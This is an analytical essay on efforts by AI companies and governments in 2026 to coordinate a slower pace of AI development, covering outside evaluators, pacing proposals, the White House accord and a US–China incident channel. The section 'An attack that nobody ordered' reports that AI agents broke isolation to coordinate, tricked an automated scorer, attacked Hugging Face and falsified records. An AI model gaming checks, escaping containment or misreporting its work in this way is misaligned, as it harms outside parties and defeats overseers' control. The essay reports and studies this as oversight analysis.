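In 2026, the two companies discussed a legally binding agreement for further tests. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), which cites The Information, each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. The companies abandoned the plan for unknown reasons after it reached the contract stage.

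Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests several reasons why mutual testing agreements are hard to sustain. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company that releases a model despite a rival's written warning may also face much greater liability if something goes wrong. A company that stays out never receives such a warning, so the more careful company takes on a legal risk that its competitor avoids. Ehsan argues that a rule that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage.

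Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would have done little about hidden capabilities, because the proposed tests left out undeployed AI models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can use such systems to build a lead in secret.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can examine unreleased models and how the company trains them. Amodei considers this the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down, and compares it to placing supervisors inside banks.

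METR's arrangements with AI companies changed considerably during 2026.

| Arrangement | What METR could examine | What the companies could control |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from February | Each company's most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI | Which non-public information METR disclosed, but not whether it published the report |
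| Review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Any part of the review, including whether METR could publish it |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Internal tools and information, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff can | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but not whether METR publishes |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything from the second of these. The embedded team has six researchers, who have company laptops and office space. Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA quotes Anthropic's terms, which let the company redact customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its model design. METR may state publicly whether it thinks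 a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are an improvement, but a right to redact can still leave outsiders with little to check. In METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence for them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust it.

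Companies could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, any time before approving the release of their information. If the company with the worst results had left, the published report would have made the industry look safer than it was. METR cites the option to leave as an example of how its need for good relationships with companies shaped the pilot. It also sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

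Avoiding comparisons makes it easier to recruit companies, but rivals who want to pace their development together need to know whether one of them is pulling ahead. Another proposal could make that harder to tell. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that companies and evaluators discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to keep them from passing on secrets. Separate teams could still run the same tests, but no evaluator would see both companies' evidence first-hand.

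Rivals must also trust the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements, and specifies that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

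But Anthropic chose these evaluators itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. An American rival might accept METR's findings anyway, but the Chinese government would probably want to choose some of the evaluators before relying on the results.

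### A common reading of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research and is meant to give governments a shared account of it. It does not test models itself. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to an advisory panel, so China has been involved in the report in a way that it has not been in the testing network.

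A second edition followed in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites it as an effort to map the existing consensus on AI risks and safety practices. The paper also finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, because the technology changes quickly. A common report can show governments exactly where experts disagree, which may keep them from arguing over settled points, but it cannot give them an agreed danger threshold when experts have not agreed on one.

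### Could better measurement change incentives?

The three developers from the earlier example each gain 5 from a step forward and lose 100 in a catastrophe. Suppose they know that the danger threshold is level 100 on a capability scale, but know only that their models are between levels 60 and 99, with every level equally likely. The next step has a one-in-40 chance of reaching the threshold, so the expected loss is 2.5, which is less than the gain of 5, and each developer advances. If an evaluation then shows that the models are between levels 90 and 99, the chance rises to one in ten and the expected loss to 10, which gives each developer a reason to stop.

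In the reverse case, the developers know that their models are exactly at level 60, but the threshold could be at any of the next 40 levels. The expected loss from the next step is again 2.5, and no further test of the models will change it. The developers need evidence about the danger itself, such as a better threat model or an uplift trial.

In AI, both kinds of uncertainty are large. Evaluations can reduce the first, and some of their evidence may also bear on the second. In the climate experiment, a warning clearly raised contributions only when it narrowed the threshold to within 10 percent. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 56 percent below the best estimate to 450 percent above it. The comparison is loose because one range describes a threshold and the other a model, but AI evaluations are far less precise than the warnings that helped in the experiment.

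Shared evaluations might also persuade a developer who doubts that the danger is near. The doubter in the earlier example, who saw a one-in-three chance of a threshold in the next 10 steps, would stop only if that chance rose to at least one half. This takes evidence twice as likely to appear if the threshold is there as if it isn't. A developer who starts at 5 percent needs evidence 19 times as likely. A test showing that a model can complete longer programming tasks might not meet even the lower standard, because doubters also expect models to improve.

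Researchers could measure whether shared evaluations have this effect. Before a test, people from several companies and governments would privately estimate what the model can do, how likely a catastrophe is at several levels of capability, and what test result would lead them to support a pause. They would repeat the estimates after seeing the results. To separate the effect of the results from that of other news, the researchers could show the results to a randomly chosen group of participants first.

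If only the first set of estimates converged, the test would have settled how capable the model was but not how dangerous. Convergence on where to pause would matter most for cooperation, though people may not do what they say they would. Earlier results give limited reason to expect convergence. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of argument barely narrowed the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which is the company's threshold. METR saw much of the same internal evidence and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold. According to METR's broader study, researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

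### Openness between rivals

Openness helps rivals who already want to cooperate, because each can check that the other is keeping its word and respond quickly if it isn't. It also helps prevent races that start from false fears, as when the United States overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. A developer that wrongly thinks it is about to be overtaken may relax when it sees its rival's real results.

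The argument against sharing results is that they may show the race is as close as companies feared. A company that thought it was far behind might find that it is only two months behind and speed up, while the leader cuts corners to stay ahead. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous when even a small lead is likely to decide it. Detailed results can also help a rival catch up by showing which methods work.

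These arguments concern different kinds of information. To enforce an agreement, a rival needs to know whether a developer has exceeded an agreed limit or started a forbidden training run, but not the developer's training methods or its score on every test. Canada's institute makes a similar distinction for government evaluators, recommending that they be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help people build weapons or let developers train their models on the test.

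An evaluator with access to several companies could examine their secrets and publish only whether each was keeping the agreement, much as a bank supervisor sees confidential accounts without passing them to other banks. But a company that learned its rival had just reached the agreed capability threshold would still know roughly how far ahead the rival was. This knowledge is less dangerous if both have promised to stop at the threshold and expect each other to do so. Without such promises, the announcement could start the race that the evaluations were meant to prevent.

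## Whether warning signs have brought developers and governments together

Test results, public warnings and accidents with AI systems are all evidence that might persuade rivals to slow down together. Developers and governments have faced public warnings and accidents since 2023, but many things changed at once around each response, so it is hard to tell what caused it.

### The pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, developers would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If developers did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments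 to impose a moratorium.

GPT-4 was an obvious place to stop because OpenAI had released it eight days earlier and it was the strongest model the public could use. But OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or training compute, so a rival could not easily tell in advance whether a training run would exceed it. Stopping there would also have preserved OpenAI's lead, and the signatories could not know whether the danger threshold was near.

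No leading developer announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company kept working on GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. No company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 within the six months, but this is weak evidence of restraint because building and testing such a model could take that long anyway.

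Amodei argues that developers could not have used a pause in 2023 well, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This fits Gan's finding that slowing down reduces risk only if people learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. The argument is weaker against the pause's other purpose, agreeing on rules and audits, because developers could have done that before they had dangerous models to study.

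### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents exercises in exploiting software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced for METR, reconstructs what some of those agents did. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had mistakenly been given impossible exercises, and they organised joint projects to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn more about how the scorer worked.

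The attack was unrelated to the targets OpenAI had assigned, and some agents joined in even though they recognised this. Some also gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own exercises. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long records to read and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators reported that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, which influenced some of their decisions about the text.

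Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could play down what they found. Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that models had done six months earlier to an AI takeover.

Some readers of the post saw the incident differently. One suggested that the agents might simply have been trying hard to complete their tasks. Another asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines without internet access. If the main failure was poor isolation, the remedy is better security. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security will be enough as agents become more capable.

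In the climate experiments, a warning gave everyone in a group the same new range for the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face provided no such range, so people who had read the same account of it could still disagree about how close the danger was.

### Calls for a slower pace

In a petition published on 28 July, about two weeks after the attack, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their petition does not mention the attack.

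Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such a statement, like a red line, could help in a coordination game but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Although it did little economic damage, Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. Less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, so Amodei wants every frontier developer to act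 as if the attack had happened to it.

The essay's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, which it could do by itself. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limit how fast AI could advance without checks. They would need government help with some of this because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Developers would continue to train models, but Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

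On 12 September, the four largest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman supported pacing, and the company also promised to admit embedded evaluators. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) found that some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that many developers depend on, opposed a slowdown and advised, "Run as fast as you can" (Guardian report, relayed in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, Slashdot, 2026).

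These endorsements went much further than anything the company heads had offered in 2023, but they required little sacrifice and, like the Magdeburg students' pledges, were not binding.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits they promised:

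- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

One of the companies' promises, to make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, clearly reflects the recent incidents. But the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

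Amodei, who wanted to slow down, and Huang, who did not, could both sign because the accord required neither to change pace, and they could hope for different things from it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. In Gan's model, the accord leaves the incentive to race unchanged, though outside audits could later help verify a stricter agreement.

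On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products designed to let AI act more independently. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some people inside the company saw the danger early, but their warnings did not prevent the attack.

The United States and China had reached a separate agreement a few days earlier. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements match closely, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

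An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a war. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the kind of case that experts from both countries had in mind, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the government that controls the network has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered an attack. The rival could use a hotline to explain that the system had malfunctioned.

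The channel may not work when it is needed. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Chinese officers wait for their leaders to agree on a response, which can take days, but an exchange of automated cyberattacks could escalate before anyone intervenes.

Even a reliable channel would not slow development. It could provide early warning if one government told the other about an incident like the July attack, but the sentence in which each government announced the channel does not require any reporting.

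### A training delay and a waiting period

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

In the AI Futures Project's model, postponing one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small partly because the company continues its other research.

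Amodei's essay also proposes an industry-wide speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. Developers already use AI for routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, so Amodei suggests a waiting period instead of banning such use entirely. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

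| Waiting period | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, used throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These AI Futures Project estimates are very uncertain. In both rows, automated research is delayed by roughly one waiting period. The waits do not simply add up across model generations, because developers can keep doing research with their older models.

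Lifland considers even the longer wait far too short. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

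Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's broader strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company hopes rivals will copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators fits this theory. But Amodei acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up, and Mowshowitz thinks the safety standards Anthropic sets are too low to justify that acceleration.

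Some critics worry that slowing down would protect established companies or help China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that it is fair to ask whether companies leading a race want it to slow for selfish reasons. But a waiting period could hurt the leader most, because it would delay use of its best model while rivals caught up. The suspicion is more serious if the largest companies write rules that only they can afford to follow.

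The objection about China is stronger against longer delays. The United States could hardly lose its lead through a delay of two or three days, but it might through a delay of several months. Lifland would accept that risk to obtain an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, however, Amodei believes the American lead leaves enough time for reasonable precautions.

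### Does a speed limit avoid the unknown threshold?

The signatories in 2023 had to name a capability level at which developers should stop. Amodei's waiting period does not require this, and it would give safety researchers some extra time wherever the danger threshold lies.

But somebody still has to decide how much to slow down. Suppose safety researchers need 36 months to learn how to control AI at the danger threshold. If the threshold is 12 months away at full speed, developers must slow to a third of that speed. If it is 24 months away, they must slow to two thirds, and if it is 48 months away, they need not slow down at all. The right speed is therefore uncertain, because nobody knows where the threshold is or how long the safety work will take.

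A speed limit on AI development is easier to correct than a fixed stopping point. If developers agree to stop at a level that turns out to be beyond the danger threshold, the agreement doesn't slow them on the way there. A speed limit gives them more time at each level to notice signs of danger, and a regulator can tighten it. It will still fail if developers pass the threshold before they know how to handle the danger.

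A company also has the same reason to cheat on a speed limit as on any other agreed limit. A wait measured in days is at least easy to understand, and an embedded evaluator could check when a company starts using a model for research. Deciding which models are "significantly" more capable would be harder, because a developer might improve its model in many small steps and argue that none was significant. The estimates in the table generously assume that the wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every improvement.

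Amodei's essay also supports blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match. Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would limit the speed of progress without requiring anyone to judge how capable or safe a model is.

### Brakes agreed in advance

Wagman, who used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, thinks it is more realistic for the United States and China to agree on when to slow AI development than to negotiate a permanent limit on its pace. The two countries would choose warning signs in advance, and both would slow or pause specified kinds of development if those signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up. Wagman's suggested signs include rapid growth in the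 research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing power.

Deciding on the response in advance would save time, which some groups in the climate experiments ran short of after a warning. It would also let governments debate what a warning should require before they know which side that would hurt.

The events of 2026 show how hard it would be to define the warning signs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clearly trying to manipulate an evaluation. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for faster AI research. Two of Wagman's signs had arguably appeared within five months, but nobody had decided how sophisticated an attempt at manipulation had to be to count as a sign, or whether an incident at one American company should slow developers everywhere.

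False alarms could also make a sign too weak to change anyone's behaviour. In the three-developer example, when the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 40 steps, the expected loss from the next step is 2.5, less than the gain of 5, so the developers advance. Suppose a warning sign appears 80 percent of the time when the threshold is within 10 steps, and 20 percent of the time when it is further away. If the sign appears, the chance that the threshold is within 10 steps rises from 25 to 57 percent. The expected loss rises to 5.7, so the developers stop even though the sign could be a false alarm.

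If the sign appears 30 percent of the time when the threshold is further away, the expected loss rises only to 4.7 and they continue. Seeing no sign can make them bolder. If the more reliable sign doesn't appear, the expected loss falls to about 0.8, although the threshold is within 10 steps in one such case out of 13. For frontier AI, nobody knows how often any of Wagman's signs would give a false alarm or fail to appear.

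A binding brake might also discourage companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July attack, but it might have hesitated if their findings could have forced it to stop training. If every developer had to brake, the company that reported an incident would not fall behind its rivals, but it would still lose time and revenue. An agreement would therefore need another way to discover incidents, such as evaluators inside each company. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheaters to run a high enough risk of being caught, and to lose enough by cheating, that complying becomes the rational choice.

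Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), writing for the research institute Chatham House, expect governments to act only after something worse has happened. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that binding global rules are close to impossible at present because the United States has little reason to constrain its industry through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. A crisis could briefly weaken this resistance, just as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

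Such opportunities close quickly, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties with agreed red lines in advance. They also propose giving AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis and preparing technical means to shut models down. These preparations would be useful even if governments could not agree on where the danger threshold was, because a visible disaster might still lead them to act.

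The strategy depends on an accident that is large enough to move governments but small enough to survive. Nothing guarantees that one will occur before the danger threshold is reached, and a clear warning is less likely if, as Cotra fears, agents learn to hide what they do. The historical examples are also mostly crises that led to reform, though Wilkinson and colleagues recognise that many crises change nothing and discuss the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary case.

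The July attack partly tested the argument they had published in March. It attracted a lot of attention but caused little damage. Within 12 weeks, governments and companies had agreed on audits and an incident channel, which were familiar ideas that required few concessions. No treaty was ready for them to sign, but they probably would not have signed a stricter one after so small a loss.

### What caused the responses

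Some responses contain traces of the July attack, but each has other plausible causes.

| Response in 2026 | Reason to think the attack contributed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call to slow down | Amodei gives the attack as one of two reasons | Faster AI-driven research, which is the other reason |
| White House Accord | Companies promise to prevent unintended hacking | Other companies' incidents, and Trump's preference for self-policing over new rules |
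| US–China incident channel | It covers AI incidents | A planned summit, and expert talks on AI and security that began in 2019 |
| Anthropic's training delay | It is meant to improve security and alignment | The company's finding that its research had accelerated; Amodei denies that an incident prompted the delay |

Commercial motives are harder to assess. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and its prospectus warned investors of catastrophic risks from its technology. A reputation for caution might attract customers and staff, but a slower company might be worth less. A cautious decision can therefore look selfish or financially costly, depending on which effect is larger.

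Developers took calls for restraint more seriously in 2026, after a visible incident, than they had in 2023, but other changes make it hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the warnings. By 2026, developers' models were far more capable and outside evaluators had experience of working inside companies. The people asking for restraint had also come to include the chief executive of a leading company, whereas many in 2023 were outside such companies.

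After the strongest warnings so far, company heads endorsed a slower pace and governments opened new ways to talk, but no two rivals adopted a binding limit on the speed or extent of their AI development. Uncertainty about the danger threshold may explain this, but so could mistrust, the prize for being first, or disagreement about the danger.

Anthropic's delay may provide better evidence. It resembles the early payments that predicted later ones in the repeated climate games, though the AI Futures Project estimates that it is small. If rivals postpone their own runs and evaluators confirm it, that would suggest that one developer's restraint can encourage restraint by others. The delay lasts until at least January 2027, so in early December it was too soon to tell whether rivals would follow.
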